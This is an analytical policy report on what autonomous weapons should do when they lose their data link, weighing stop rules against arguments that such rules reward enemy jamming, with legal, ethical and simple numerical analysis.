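# Autonomous weapons that lose contact: would armed forces accept rules that make them stop?

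## What a weapon can do when it loses contact

An autonomous weapon is one that, once activated, can select and attack targets without further action by an operator. Simple versions have existed for decades. The Israeli Harpy, a drone that searches for enemy radar transmitters and destroys them, dates from the early 1990s. Interest in more capable ones has grown partly because remotely flown drones depend on a radio link, and enemies have become good at breaking it, most visibly in Ukraine. Someone therefore has to decide before launch what an autonomous weapon will do if it loses contact. It might stop, carry on, or carry on within limits that a commander set in advance. Soldiers, governments and campaigners disagree about which it should do, and about whether any armed force would accept a rule that makes its weapons stop.

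### The data link and how it fails

A data link is the radio, satellite or cable connection that carries an operator's commands to a weapon, such as to turn, point its camera, attack or break off. It also sends back video, the weapon's position and its battery level. An order to break off takes only a few bytes, while live video takes millions, so an operator on a poor link may still be able to call off an attack but see too little to know that they should.

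In 2018 the defence reporter Kelsey Atherton described software that DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, was funding to let groups of drones work under jamming. Under the specification, developers could count on no more than 50 kilobits per second back to a human commander. Paul Scharre, who has written a book on autonomous weapons, compared that to a 1990s modem and estimated that it could carry a snapshot of military objects about every other second. An operator cannot fly an aircraft from snapshots but can perhaps supervise one that flies itself, so, as Atherton pointed out, low-bandwidth links move operators from piloting to supervising.

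"Degraded communications" can mean a slow or intermittent link, an untrustworthy one, or none at all. Jamming drowns the signal in noise. A jammer near the target can block commands to the weapon while the video still reaches an operator many kilometres away, who then watches an attack without being able to end it. Spoofing replaces the true signal with a false one. This is worse in one respect, because the link appears to be working, so a weapon designed to react to a lost signal will not react to a convincing false one. A 2019 safety briefing from the NDIA, the US defence industry's association, listed the "loss, or suspected loss, of data feed integrity" among hazards that the existing safety guidance for unmanned systems did not address.

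Links also fail without enemy action. *Defining Autonomy*, a 2026 analysis by Kateryna Bondar and Matt Mande of the Washington think tank CSIS, lists terrain, distance and the curvature of the Earth as causes alongside electronic warfare, and notes that most of today's unmanned systems fall or drift off course when they lose the connection. Links are even harder to maintain underwater. The sea absorbs most radio waves within a short distance, so a submerged vehicle has to trail a cable, raise an antenna or use sound, which carries little data. The software on board registers that no valid message has arrived for some number of seconds, but it often cannot determine whether the cause is a jammer, a hill, a broken antenna or a dead operator.

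Losing the data link is a different fault from losing satellite navigation (GPS), although an enemy will often try to cause both at once. If only GPS fails, an operator can often steer the weapon by its camera picture. If only the link fails, the weapon can hold its position or fly home, but no one can change its orders. If both fail, the weapon may not be able to follow instructions such as "return to base" or "stay inside this area", because each depends on having a correct position. It then needs another way to find its position, such as matching the ground below against stored images. Bondar and Mande treat navigating without GPS as a separate task from finding a target and choosing how to strike it.

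### Who chooses the target

Countries have not agreed on a definition of an autonomous weapon. Discussions usually refer to the glossary of the US Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), the directive that governs such weapons in the US armed forces. (This report calls the department the Pentagon; it has also used the name Department of War since 2025.) The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) ordered an update to the directive within 90 days, but the definitions below are from the January 2023 version. They classify weapons by who selects the target, not by how sophisticated the machine is.

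A semi-autonomous weapon is meant to attack only the individual targets, or specific target groups, that an operator has selected. It may handle tasks by itself such as tracking, timing the shot and terminal guidance, which is onboard steering that keeps it on its target through the last part of the flight. One example is the Switchblade 600, a loitering munition, which is an armed drone that circles an area until it finds a target and then destroys itself in the attack. According to Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, an operator flew the earlier versions and picked the target, and the guidance system could pursue that target even if the connection dropped.

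A "specific target group" can be a particular formation of enemy tanks, but not a general class such as a model of tank. The Harpy therefore counts as autonomous, because its users send it to attack radar emitters as a class and no person chooses the particular radar it hits.

An operator-supervised weapon is an autonomous weapon whose operator can step in and end an attack before the damage becomes unacceptable. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) uses the shorthand "human on the loop" for these weapons, "in the loop" for semi-autonomous ones and "out of the loop" for the rest. Anduril, a US arms company, has marketed its Altius 600 and 700 drones as having an operator "on the loop". But Just Security also cites a 2023 interview in which the company's chief executive said the operator makes the final call on every attack, which would make the Altius semi-autonomous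 in use. A weapon's category therefore depends on how it is used as well as on the weapon itself.

If the link fails, a semi-autonomous weapon that already has its target can finish the attack and remain semi-autonomous. One that has no target yet must either abandon the attack or select a target itself, which makes it an autonomous weapon in mid-flight. An operator-supervised weapon keeps that label even after it loses its supervisor, because the label depends on how its makers designed it. Wood, Robbins and colleagues (2026) similarly observe in *Stop Saying "AI"* that drones fitted with the modules Ukrainian firms sell for use under jamming are often not autonomous weapons in ordinary use, but can act as such when direct control breaks down. To know which sort of weapon this is, a buyer has to ask how it behaves without a link.

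### Twelve minutes into the flight

In a hypothetical but ordinary case, a commander sends a loitering munition with 40 minutes' endurance to attack air-defence radars in a square 10 km on a side. An operator watches through its camera and can call off any attack. At minute 12 the operator loses the link to the munition, which has enough endurance left to fly over the 100-square-kilometre area for another 28 minutes.

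After losing contact, the munition follows its lost-link behaviour, which its makers programmed and its users may have adjusted before launch. One can describe this behaviour by its effect on the permission state, meaning the set of actions the software may take at a given moment without new human input. At minute 12, that set can shrink, stay the same or grow.

The munition can return or circle. If it flew straight out at a steady speed, it can get home as long as it turns round before minute 20, so at minute 12 it still has time. But its own side may not want it back, because it would be carrying a live warhead towards them. A 2018 briefing from the NDIA listed both unsafe returns to base and lost communications as hazards. Circling gives the link a chance to recover but uses battery, and the munition must still come down somewhere by minute 40.

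The weapon can abort by disarming its warhead and crashing, or it can blow itself up over empty ground. Either way, its owner loses a munition and the radars it was sent to attack keep working. Free-falling and gliding weapons have fewer choices. They cannot go home or wait, so their default has to be a place to land, as a US Air Force test showed in December 2020. An F-16 released two small guided bombs with software that let them share information and divide targets between them. AFRL, the Air Force's research laboratory, reported that the bombs picked two targets, but that a faulty software load kept the new guidance commands from reaching the navigation system. Without updated coordinates, both bombs hit a "fail-safe target location". The fault was internal and had nothing to do with jamming.

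A third possibility is to finish the attack on a target that a human chose. If the operator had marked one radar at minute 11, terminal guidance could complete the dive, much as the Switchblade's does. TAF Drones, a Ukrainian manufacturer, sells a module that it says keeps a drone on target through electronic warfare, even if the target is moving. The operator can no longer call off the attack, however, and it is hard to say how long the original choice remains valid. Just Security describes a case in which a brigade launches a drone swarm at a particular tank formation 20 minutes after aerial reconnaissance found it. By the time the swarm arrives, the tanks have scattered, and it is unclear whether hunting them one by one still carries out the original decision or amounts to a new one. A one-minute-old mark on a stationary radar seems safe enough to act on, but it is of very little use if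 the radar leaves and another vehicle parks in its place at minute 25.

Or the munition can choose new targets within limits that the commander fixed before launch: the area, time, target types and conditions. In the example, it would attack any transmitter inside the square that matched its stored list of air-defence radars, until minute 40. The Harpy works roughly like this. So did the Air Force's bombs, until the software fault. They had a set of collaborative behaviours called "plays", and according to the defence publisher Janes (2021), the system could select only from that set and could not break the rules of engagement its planners had defined. During the flight the bombs' seekers detected a GPS jammer, and the preloaded rules ranked other targets above it. Such limits can therefore be built, but they cover only what the commander thought of before launch. A listed radar that moved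 next to a clinic at minute 30 would still meet all of them.

Last, the munition could be free to leave the square or attack other kinds of target, depending on what its software rated as promising. Wood and colleagues describe "full mission autonomy" similarly, as a system that gets a broad goal and works out its own plan of attack. How close anyone has come to this is disputed. Ukrainian intelligence has described Russia's V2U drone as autonomous, and the drone can reportedly find, select and strike targets without an operator. Bondar and Mande at CSIS write that nobody has fielded true end-to-end autonomy on a single platform and that the V2U comes closest, but they later write that Russia is already fielding fully autonomous systems. These claims are hard to reconcile, and the public evidence does not settle which is right. Even if the V2U performs as reported, it might be working from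 a target list and a map, which would put it among the weapons with preset limits.

In this report, a stop rule is a built-in requirement that a weapon stop selecting or attacking targets when a stated condition occurs, such as loss of contact. A weapon can comply by returning, circling, aborting or self-destructing. It breaks the rule if it chooses new targets, even within set limits. Drafters would have to specify whether it may finish attacking a target that a human chose, since a ban on selecting targets would allow this but a ban on attacking them would not.

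### Safe for whom?

Engineers call a machine fail-safe if a fault leads to the least harmful available state. When a lift's cable snaps, for example, brakes clamp the rails, and the passengers are stuck but alive. Stopping a weapon, unlike stopping a lift, can put people in danger. If the radar-hunting munition stops at minute 12, any bystanders in the square are safer, but whichever aircrew has to fly past the surviving radars is at greater risk. If a warship's missile defence loses its connection to the operator and stops while anti-ship missiles are a minute away, the ship may sink with everyone aboard. For that weapon, over open sea and with incoming missiles as its only targets, the least harmful state may well be to keep firing.

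The term "fail-safe" is used with opposite meanings. Wood and colleagues call onboard autonomy a "fail-safe" because it lets a jammed drone's mission succeed after contact is lost, whereas an arms-control advocate who asks for a fail-safe wants the mission to end at that point. In the Air Force's case, the fail-safe was a location on the ground, where two bombs exploded.

The directive's glossary does not remove the ambiguity, but it shows where the Pentagon stands on it. Its definition of "failure" includes degraded communications, jamming and spoofing. Minimising failure means reducing the risk of unintended engagements to an acceptable level "while meeting mission objectives", and the Department of Defense adds that it does not mean reaching the lowest possible risk by never attacking. An unintended engagement is the use of force against people or things that commanders and operators did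 not mean to attack, and it includes unacceptable collateral damage. On these definitions, a munition that abandons its mission at minute 12 may also have failed, since it did not perform its function, but this is not the kind of failure the directive is chiefly meant to prevent.

### Three kinds of halt

"Stop" is also ambiguous. It can mean ending one attack, as when a munition pulls out of its dive and resumes its search. It can mean disabling one weapon so that it attacks nothing more. Or it can mean stopping a whole force, including the units that nobody can currently reach, as a ceasefire requires. The Pentagon's directive covers the first two. If a weapon cannot complete an engagement within the intended time and area, the directive requires it to end the engagement or get new operator input. The directive also requires clear procedures for operators to deactivate a system's functions.

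These halts depend on the link in different ways. Calling off a dive requires a working connection in its last seconds or an onboard trigger. Disabling a weapon can be left to a timer, and the battery of the munition in the example acts as one. Stopping a force requires an order that reaches every unit, or an expiry date built into any unit the order might not reach. If the two governments sign a ceasefire that takes effect at minute 15, the munition could still attack in breach of it for 25 minutes. That is a short time, but the period would be much longer for a weapon that can wait on the seabed for months.

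A rule that makes weapons stop when they lose contact halts every cut-off unit without anyone having to send an order. That is what a ceasefire needs, but the rule also lets an enemy with a jammer stop the weapons in the middle of a battle. People who have thought about the problem divide, roughly, over which of these effects matters more.

Some people argue that a weapon should stop choosing and attacking targets once it loses contact, because nobody can correct its mistakes or update its instructions if circumstances change.

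Others argue that a weapon that loses contact should carry on. They say that a rule making it stop would encourage enemies to jam its communications, and that armies already expect subordinates who are out of contact to act on the commander's stated intent, a doctrine called mission command.

A third group would let the weapon keep attacking without a link, but only within the area, time, target types and conditions that a commander set before launch.

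## The case for weapons that stop choosing targets when contact is lost

People who want a weapon to stop when it loses contact hold one of two positions. Some want a person to control every use of force from start to finish, so they oppose a weapon that keeps searching for targets without its operator, as they would any other use of force outside human control. Others accept a weapon that chooses its own targets while someone supervises it, and object only to its choosing new ones after supervision ends.

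### Control throughout, or no new targets

Human Rights Watch and Harvard Law School's International Human Rights Clinic ask states to ban weapons that by their nature select and attack targets without "meaningful human control", to ban autonomous weapons that target people, and to regulate all other autonomous weapons so that no one can use them without such control. The two groups don't mention jamming in these proposals, but if an operator controls a weapon over a data link, that control ends when the link does, and on this view the attacks have to end too. Stop Killer Robots, a campaign that Human Rights Watch co-founded in 2012, makes much the same demand to soldiers in *Military and killer robots*, and adds that it does not oppose weapons under meaningful human control or military AI in general. Its supporters include John MacBride, a retired lieutenant colonel whose open letter invites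 serving and former military personnel to call for a ban, and Lode Dewaegheneire, an officer in the Belgian Air Force for more than 30 years.

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the law of war, asks for somewhat less. An ICRC official stressed in August 2026 that it does not want to ban all autonomous weapons, according to Al-Monitor (2026). The ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2025) calls for bans on autonomous weapons whose effects users cannot sufficiently understand, predict or explain, and on those that target people. It would restrict the rest by type of target, area, duration and situation. It would also require human supervision, with the ability to step in and deactivate the weapon or, "where necessary", self-destruction or self-neutralisation. That last requirement comes close to a stop rule, because a weapon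 that no one can reach has to deactivate itself. The other restrictions look more like preset limits. The ICRC's definition of an autonomous weapon excludes one that locks on to a target someone has already chosen, so its paper does not cover a munition that completes an attack on a radar its operator marked.

The narrower position, which bars only new targets, corresponds to the first of three sets of orders that Scharre (2016), in *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk*, described for a drone that loses contact. A "fail-safe" drone attacks only targets that a person has already authorised, and may not use lethal force even to defend itself. A "fail-dangerous" drone may also shoot back if attacked. A "fail-deadly" drone may attack any new target it finds. Bills in the US Congress would impose roughly the fail-safe rule. Scharre does not go that far. He thinks limited self-defence might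 be warranted, and he concedes in a footnote that fail-deadly orders may sometimes put friendly forces at less risk overall. But writing before the jamming in Ukraine, he doubted that drones needed to attack new targets without contact, since jam-resistant radios could still reach a person in a nearby vehicle.

### What the operator last saw

In the earlier example, the operator last sees the square at minute 12, and the munition's battery lasts another 28 minutes. In that time, a family may drive in, or a radar crew may come out with their hands up. The law protects an enemy who surrenders or is too badly wounded to fight, but a stored target profile describes things like shape, heat or radio signals, which may not change when a person gains that protection.

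The ICRC would therefore limit autonomous weapons to targets whose status is likely to stay the same between activation and strike. Radars, missiles and warships qualify because they are military objectives by nature. A lorry or a house is a lawful target only while someone is using it for military purposes, so its status can change after the weapon is activated. The ICRC considers this problem difficult if not impossible to solve when the targets are people.

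So the argument's strength depends heavily on the target. An enemy warship in an empty sea is much the same target after three hours without contact, but in a town three minutes may be too long. Radars fall in between. They remain military targets, but people nearby move, which can change the harm the commander has to weigh. In the letter, MacBride complains about much older information, the programming written "in a sterile laboratory years before" the attack. A stop rule doesn't address that, because the programming is just as old when the link works.

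### Mistakes that no one can see

Scharre retells a case from the 1999 air campaign over Kosovo in which a link let an American F-15E crew steer a weapon away from a church. On 17 April the crew launched the guided weapon at coordinates where their headquarters expected to find a Serbian early-warning radar. The weapons officer steered it using the picture from a sensor in its nose. Twelve seconds before impact, the picture became clearer and showed what looked like a church steeple. With three seconds left, the officer steered the weapon into an empty field. The recording showed the outline of a Serbian Orthodox church and nothing that anyone could positively identify as a radar.

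This is a good argument for keeping contact, but it supports the narrower position less well, because people had chosen that target. If the weapon had been able to guide itself and lost its link 13 seconds before impact, a rule against selecting new targets would have let it continue into the church. Only a requirement for control throughout the flight would cover this case, and that would rule out many guided weapons that armed forces regard as ordinary.

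An operator often learns of an error only after the first wrong attack, and can then only prevent further ones. Scharre therefore measures a weapon's "damage potential", the harm it could do after it starts to go wrong and before anyone can correct it. This harm depends on the weapon's warhead, rate of attack, ammunition and reach, and on how long the correction takes. When no one can contact the weapon, it may go uncorrected until it runs out of ammunition or fuel.

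Scharre has compared an autonomous weapon that keeps attacking in error to a runaway gun, a defective machine gun that goes on firing after the gunner releases the trigger. In the Common Dreams (2021) account of the comparison, the gunner can at least break the ammunition belt or point the barrel somewhere safe, while autonomous weapons by definition have no such safeguard. That overstates the difference, because an operator-supervised weapon has a safeguard as long as the operator can reach it. Scharre notes that crews on ships, bases and vehicles have hardwired connections to the missile defences they supervise and can physically disable them. Losing contact is therefore a rarer problem for a warship's own defences than for a drone with a distant operator.

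A remote "kill switch" is a poor substitute for having a person present. Defense One's *Keeping Killer Robots on a Tight Leash* points out that the switch works only if the communications link works and the weapon still responds to commands. A rule that makes the weapon stop choosing targets when it loses contact does not depend on either condition.

### Six wrong attacks, or three hundred

Some invented figures help to show what scale does to the problem. Suppose that 200 armed drones lose contact for 3 hours, that each makes 0.5 attacks an hour, and that 2% of attacks hit the wrong thing:

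200 × 0.5 × 3 = 300 attacks, of which 300 × 0.02 = 6 are wrong.

The drones must carry more than one shot each, since 200 single-use munitions could make at most 200 attacks. A stop rule would prevent the 6 wrong attacks but also the 294 right ones, and no commander would regard that as a small loss. It is also not obvious that people would do better. If operators with working links also made mistakes in 2% of attacks, they too would average 6 wrong attacks in 300.

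But drones that run the same software do not err independently, so their wrong attacks can be concentrated in a few periods. If they did err independently, a 3-hour period with more than 12 wrong attacks would come up less than once in a hundred. Suppose instead that the software's only flaw makes the drones mistake a certain civilian radar for a military one, and that the conditions that trigger it occur in only one period out of 50. In that period all 300 attacks are wrong, and in the other 49 none are. The error rate is still 2% and the average is still 6, but an army that tested the drones for ten such periods would have about an 82% chance (0.98 to the power of 10) of never seeing the flaw.

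Real flaws would seldom be so neat, and most would presumably fall between these extremes. Scharre's point is that human errors tend to be idiosyncratic. One soldier's mistake can kill many people, but thousands of soldiers are extremely unlikely to make the same mistake in the same way at once, whereas a software flaw in one weapon is likely to exist in every identical weapon. He also warns against taking comfort from a low error rate. An army might think a weapon safe if it had a 1 in 10,000 chance of attacking its own side. In a large campaign, though, with millions of encounters between weapons and friendly forces, that could still mean hundreds of such attacks. (He takes the "millions" from an official inquiry into the Patriot missile batteries that shot down two friendly aircraft in 2003.)

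The possibility of clustered errors matters more for the stop rule than the expected six errors. An operator who saw the first few drones attack a civilian radar could halt the rest. With the links down, no one could halt them, and the drones would keep making an error they could not detect.

### What a human mistake shows

In *We Shot the Wrong People*, Ramos (2026), a former platoon leader, describes a firefight in the mountains of Khowst, Afghanistan, in August 2009. His platoon of US Army Rangers had been fighting for about twenty hours. Intercepted enemy radio traffic indicated that fighters were tracking the patrol and closing in. Snipers reported seeing movement through their scopes, and the machine-gun team confirmed it. Ramos authorised them to shoot, but they fired on the wrong location. Two Rangers were wounded, one by a gunshot and the other by a ricochet that nearly blinded him.

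Ramos concludes that machines may inform a decision to kill but should not make it, at least in close ground combat. He accepts that autonomous weapons may work in emptier settings, such as the open ocean or high altitude. He also accepts that software that compared the sensor feeds and flagged contradictions might have changed the outcome that day.

The most relevant part of the episode is what happened after the mistake. A panicked radio call told Ramos that something had gone wrong, and he immediately told his commander that the decision and the responsibility were his. A weapon out of contact cannot receive such a call. The episode is weak evidence about machines, though, because no machine made a decision in it. It also doesn't show that contact prevents mistakes, since the radios worked and the person in charge had, as he says, every advantage. A supporter of autonomous weapons could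 cite it just as easily.

### The duty to cancel an attack

The legal argument starts from article 57 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions and applies mainly to wars between states. The article requires attackers to cancel or suspend an attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not a military one, or that the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the military advantage. The treaty binds more than 170 states, including Russia and Ukraine. It does not bind the United States, which signed but never ratified it, or Israel, India and Turkey, which never signed. The International Committee of the Red Cross holds that the duty to cancel is also part of customary law, which would bind these four states too.

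The argument is that if attackers must be able to cancel an attack, they may not use a weapon that keeps attacking after they have lost the means to cancel. But the duty to cancel applies only when a reason to do so "becomes apparent", and no one will see that reason if the operator's screen is blank. Nor does an artillery crew break the law merely because it cannot call back a shell.

The ICRC answers that each strike by an autonomous weapon is an attack that begins when a person activates the weapon, though it acknowledges that lawyers disagree about this. The commander must therefore be satisfied at activation that every strike the weapon might make, anywhere in its area and at any time while it is active, would be lawful, allowing for all reasonably foreseeable changes. Where the enemy routinely jams communications, losing contact is foreseeable, so the commander has to plan for it.

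This gives a commander a strong reason to make the weapon stop wherever the assessment depends on someone watching. The weapon may still carry on over an empty stretch of sea, where the commander can make that assessment in advance for the whole period. The law as the ICRC reads it therefore supports a stop rule only for some uses. A universal rule would need a new treaty or a national decision.

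### Someone to answer for each attack

Ramos could say "my decision" because he had authorised that particular attack. Stop Killer Robots argues that an autonomous weapon breaks this link between the user and the attack, because the user does not determine exactly where, when or against what it applies force. Defense One predicted a related problem for the military profession, in which soldiers would be responsible for switching the weapon on, but the engineers who designed it would be responsible for selecting targets.

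Castellanos-Jankiewicz (2026), in *AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules*, argues that jamming makes it even harder to hold people liable, because liability then depends only on what they did before launch. International criminal law generally requires intent, and he thinks prosecutors are unlikely to charge a commander whose weapon kills unforeseeably while no one can observe it. His main example is a Russian drone that killed three civilians in Zaporizhzhia in July 2026. Its users had programmed it to destroy a category of target, propane tanks at a petrol station, and he writes that no one had selected the victims. The drone flew without any link to an operator, failed to clear a building and exploded near people who were taking shelter.

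That drone seems to have killed because it flew badly, not because it chose the wrong target, and a cruise missile might have done the same. *Faster, not wiser* (Moffett, 2026) places the fault earlier, arguing that treating all fuel canisters as targets was probably a war crime in itself. If so, the people who chose that category could be held responsible. A rule that takes effect only when contact is lost would not have applied to this drone, which never had a link. Unless the rule also covers weapons that fly without a link from the start, an army could avoid it by leaving out the radio.

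A common reply is that the commander who launches a weapon remains responsible for what it does. Deveraux (2026), in a monograph for the US Army War College, urges the Pentagon to define what appropriate human judgment means throughout the process rather than fixate on what an operator can do after activation. The ICRC agrees that responsibility stays with people. But it is unclear whether courts would hold a commander to account for a death that no one foresaw. A stop rule would not settle that question, but it would shorten the time in which such deaths can happen.

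### Missiles that already fly beyond recall

The main objection to all four arguments is that armed forces have long used weapons that no one can call back. The American HARM missile, for example, homes in on the signals of enemy radars and needs no further input after launch. If it is wrong to let a weapon attack when its operator can neither see nor stop it, the HARM should be as objectionable as a drone that has lost its link, yet few people propose to ban the missile.

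The reply comes from Scharre's comparison of two weapons that attack radars, the HARM and the Harpy. They could in principle use the same seeker and software. But the HARM flies for about four and a half minutes and needs a known or likely radar to aim at to be effective, so whoever fires it can consider that radar and its surroundings. The Harpy can search a wide area for more than two and a half hours, so its user can judge only whether attacking radars in that area is acceptable in general. If the seeker mistakes a civilian object for a radar, the HARM will hit the object only if it lies in the small area the seeker covers during the short time it is active. The Harpy is far more likely to come across such an object because it searches a larger area for longer.

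Multiplying the area a weapon searches by its search time gives a rough measure of the difference, here using invented numbers. A missile that scans 4 square kilometres for one minute scores 4. The munition in the earlier example, which searches 100 square kilometres for 28 minutes, scores 2,800, or 700 times as much. Scharre envisages some reusable drones that carry several missiles and stay up for 8 to 24 hours, which could give them far higher scores.

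The reply answers the objection as stated, but it makes the difference between a Harpy and a homing missile one of degree. A Harpy confined to one square kilometre for five minutes would pose about as little danger as a homing missile, with or without a link. Supporters of a stop rule then have to explain why a weapon should stop when it loses contact, if tight enough limits on area and time would do. Their best answer is probably that a commander sets those limits based on what is known at launch, and only someone still in contact can find out that it is no longer true.

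## The case that a stop rule rewards jamming

If a weapon stops when it loses its data link, an enemy can stop it by jamming the link, without having to shoot it down or hide from it. A number of officers, officials and analysts therefore think a stop rule would invite jamming.

### A transmitter instead of a missile

Clayton Swope, who works on aerospace security at CSIS, makes this argument in *Bring on the unstoppable rise of thinking war machines* (2024). He doubts that the US armed forces will find a lasting cure for jamming. A fix that works one week may be obsolete the next, so nobody can guarantee human control from one mission to the next. He writes that soldiers who lose contact with their commanders can still survive and win, but remotely operated machines that lose contact do not work. He wants machines that can decide for themselves what to destroy and whom to kill, with a second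 mode that keeps a person in the loop.

The comparison with soldiers makes the machines seem slightly more trustworthy than they are, since commanders trust soldiers who are out of contact partly because soldiers can notice that the situation has changed. But Swope also makes an argument that does not depend on this comparison. He expects Russia and China to be more willing to jam as much of the spectrum as they can once they have weapons that can fight without radio, since they will not need the spectrum themselves.

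Others also expect links to fail. The Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, advises US forces to assume that their communications will be denied, degraded, intermittent or limited in the next major war. Michael Horowitz, whose Pentagon office rewrote the directive on autonomous weapons in 2023, writes in *Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2025) that they are increasingly critical because the United States may have to fight in the Indo-Pacific without reliable communications. The Army lawyer Jeffrey Thurnher warned in *No One at the Controls* (2012) that weapons that depend on a link to an operator would be very vulnerable to jamming and cyber attack.

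*The Autonomous Battlefield* (2026), a Foreign Affairs essay by the retired general David Petraeus and Isaac Flanagan, describes formations of air, ground and sea drones that work within preset boundaries. Petraeus and Flanagan expect these formations to keep up an offensive even when jamming cuts the links across entire sectors, and they write that the side that waits for human approval will lose.

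Burak Oktenli, an independent researcher writing for the Modern War Institute at West Point, expects critics to object that if a weapon's permissions narrow whenever its information gets worse, the enemy will "jam continuously and create sanctuary". A headquarters with a powerful jammer would be such a sanctuary, because every weapon that obeyed the rule would stop attacking once it came within the jammer's range. Oktenli replies that permissions can narrow without vanishing.

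### What jamming is worth

A simple model shows how much depends on the cost of a mistake. Suppose a munition loses its link before it attacks. Let p be the chance that it hits a correct target if it carries on, V the value of that hit, q the chance that it hits something wrong, and C the cost of doing so. Carrying on is worth pV − qC, and stopping is worth nothing. With invented figures of p = 0.7, V = 10, q = 0.05 and C = 60:

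0.7 × 10 − 0.05 × 60 = 7 − 3 = +4.

The commander would want this munition to carry on. But if a wrong hit counts as a loss of 200, perhaps because the munition is over a town, the result is 7 − 10 = −3, and the commander would want it to stop even if no treaty or directive required it. Carrying on and stopping are equally good when C, the loss from a wrong hit, is 140.

Now suppose the same attack is worth 8 with a working link, because an operator can pick better targets and call off bad attacks. Suppose also that the defender gains whatever the attacker loses. With C at 60, jamming a munition that carries on reduces the value of the attack from 8 to 4, so the defender gains 4. Jamming a munition that has a stop rule reduces it from 8 to 0, so the defender gains 8, twice as much.

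Whether the enemy then jams more depends on how much it loses by jamming. Jammers can disrupt their own side's radios, and they attract fire. Swope notes that Ukrainian forces seem to be attacking jammers with munitions that home in on their signals. If the enemy loses 6 per attack by jamming, it will jam only if there is a stop rule, and the side with the rule loses the full 8 by having it. If the enemy loses only 2, it will jam with or without the rule, and the side with the rule loses 4 by having it.

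Both sides in the war in Ukraine already jam heavily, so a stop rule would probably do little to encourage jamming there. It can still make the existing jamming more effective, which would give armed forces good reason to mind the rule even if the enemy bought no more transmitters.

### What the numbers leave out

The model assumes that the attacker's loss is the defender's gain, which is often wrong. The supervised attack's value of 8 could come from an 86% chance of a correct hit and a 1% chance of a wrong one (8.6 − 0.6). A defender who cares only about protecting its own military targets then gains 8.6 by jamming a munition with a stop rule, but only 1.6 by jamming one without (8.6 − 7). For this defender, the rule makes jamming more than five times as rewarding, which strengthens the case against the rule.

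But jamming a munition that carries on without contact also raises the chance of a wrong hit from 1% to 5%, and the victims may be the defender's own civilians. This would give the defender a reason not to jam. None of these writers appeals to this ugly deterrent. There may also be a legal deterrent. Because drones that are jammed off course still come down somewhere, the Lieber Institute's *Jamming Enemy Weapon Systems and the Law of Targeting* asks how the rules on targeting apply to a state that diverts them this way.

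Political harm is harder to include in C. A strike on a school or an ally's ship might lead a government to withdraw the weapon, and the government would bear that loss long after the commander had made the calculation. Even a correct hit can do political harm. Petraeus and Flanagan argue that no algorithm can determine whether a strike will create more enemies than it removes. If it creates more, V could be negative.

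The model also treats each attack as a separate event, although attacks provoke responses. Petraeus and Flanagan describe how one side's autonomous weapons could attack at machine speed and the other side's autonomous defences could respond in kind, leading within minutes to an exchange that no commander intended. If each unsupervised attack carried a 1 in 1,000 chance of a clash valued at −5,000, that risk alone would subtract 5, turning the +4 into −1. Nobody knows the real probability, and the result depends heavily on it.

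Treating stopping as worth zero leaves out some reasons to carry on. If the target is a gun firing at the commander's own troops, stopping may leave them under fire. But the commander may have another way to destroy the gun, and a drone that comes home can fly again.

Finally, jamming can't stop a weapon that carries on without its link, so an enemy will try other attacks to which the weapon is still exposed, such as decoys. China's armed forces have published doctrine on attacking an opponent's AI by corrupting its data and disrupting its algorithms, according to Petraeus and Flanagan. If such attacks work, p falls and q rises.

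### The last kilometre

Much of the jamming argument concerns attacks that a person has already ordered. A drone flying towards a jammer may lose its link in the last kilometre, after its operator has picked the target. Horowitz told Jordan Schneider in *Autonomous Weapons 101 + Dario v Hegseth* that the ability to continue at that point is "an absolute necessity" for militaries that face heavy electronic warfare. The Cipher Brief's *Human vs Machine* reports that most autonomy in use is for terminal guidance, navigation through jamming or collision avoidance rather than independent target selection.

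So the part of the argument best supported by practice is a reason to let munitions finish attacks they have already started. It is a strong objection to a rule that requires human control until impact, but hardly an objection to the narrower rule that bars only new targets. Suppose that 6 in 10 jammed munitions already have a target, and that carrying on is worth 4 in every case. The narrower rule keeps 0.6 × 4 = 2.4 of that value on average, which reduces the defender's gain from jamming to 5.6, from 8 if jammed munitions may not attack at all.

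The enemy could respond by moving its jammers forward, so that links fail before operators have found anything to attack. Terminal guidance would not help then, and the attacker would need either a munition that chooses its own targets or a better link.

Another Modern War Institute article describes how jamming in Ukraine led to drones tethered to their operators by fibre-optic cable. A jammer cannot block a cable, but Horowitz asks what happens if somebody cuts it. A cable also limits how far the drone can fly. In 2018, Alexander Kott, chief scientist of the Army Research Laboratory, told Atherton that congestion and jamming would make remote operation a challenge. Over longer distances, supervision through a low-bandwidth radio link would partly solve that problem.

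Vitaliy Goncharuk (2025), in *Chasing True AI Autonomy*, goes much further and calls for machines that can complete a whole mission without GPS, outside data or human instructions, and, within five years, systems that can determine their own missions. He runs a company that develops autonomous systems for drones and robots, so he has a commercial interest in the argument.

Goncharuk's most affecting example is a robot vehicle that loses its link while evacuating a wounded soldier and halts in the line of fire. That is a good reason to let the vehicle drive itself, but a stop rule would still allow that. He also cites Ukraine's shortage of drone pilots, who need at least three months of basic training. Autonomy would let one person supervise several drones, but that person would still need a link to them.

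### Too fast for approval

Some attacks leave no time for a person to approve the response. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, gave two examples, which SecurityWeek reported in *Pentagon’s Chief Tech Officer Says He Clashed With AI Company Anthropic*. In one, the United States has 90 seconds to respond to a Chinese hypersonic missile, and a human operator may not be able to tell by eye what to shoot at. In the other, a laser shoots down drones over a base while the soldiers sleep. The Cipher Brief makes a similar point about mass drone attacks, in which requiring a person to approve every interception could lead to more civilian and military deaths than letting a supervised system fire at once.

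These are strong reasons to let a weapon choose new targets, but they concern whether a person must approve each target, not what the weapon should do when it loses contact. For example, the US Navy has used the Phalanx, a rapid-fire gun, to protect ships since 1980. If more missiles approach than the operator can handle, the operator switches it to automatic. A rule about lost contact doesn't take effect as long as someone is beside the switch. It matters only if contact fails during the attack, and an exemption for weapons that defend ships and bases would cover most such cases.

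The Pentagon may not want exemptions, though. Michael says Anthropic offered exceptions to its ban on using its AI in fully autonomous weapons, including for the hypersonic missile and a drone swarm. He says he refused because he couldn't predict every use that might arise over 20 years. Anthropic disputes parts of his account. He was objecting to a supplier's terms, and the Pentagon might think differently about a rule it could amend itself.

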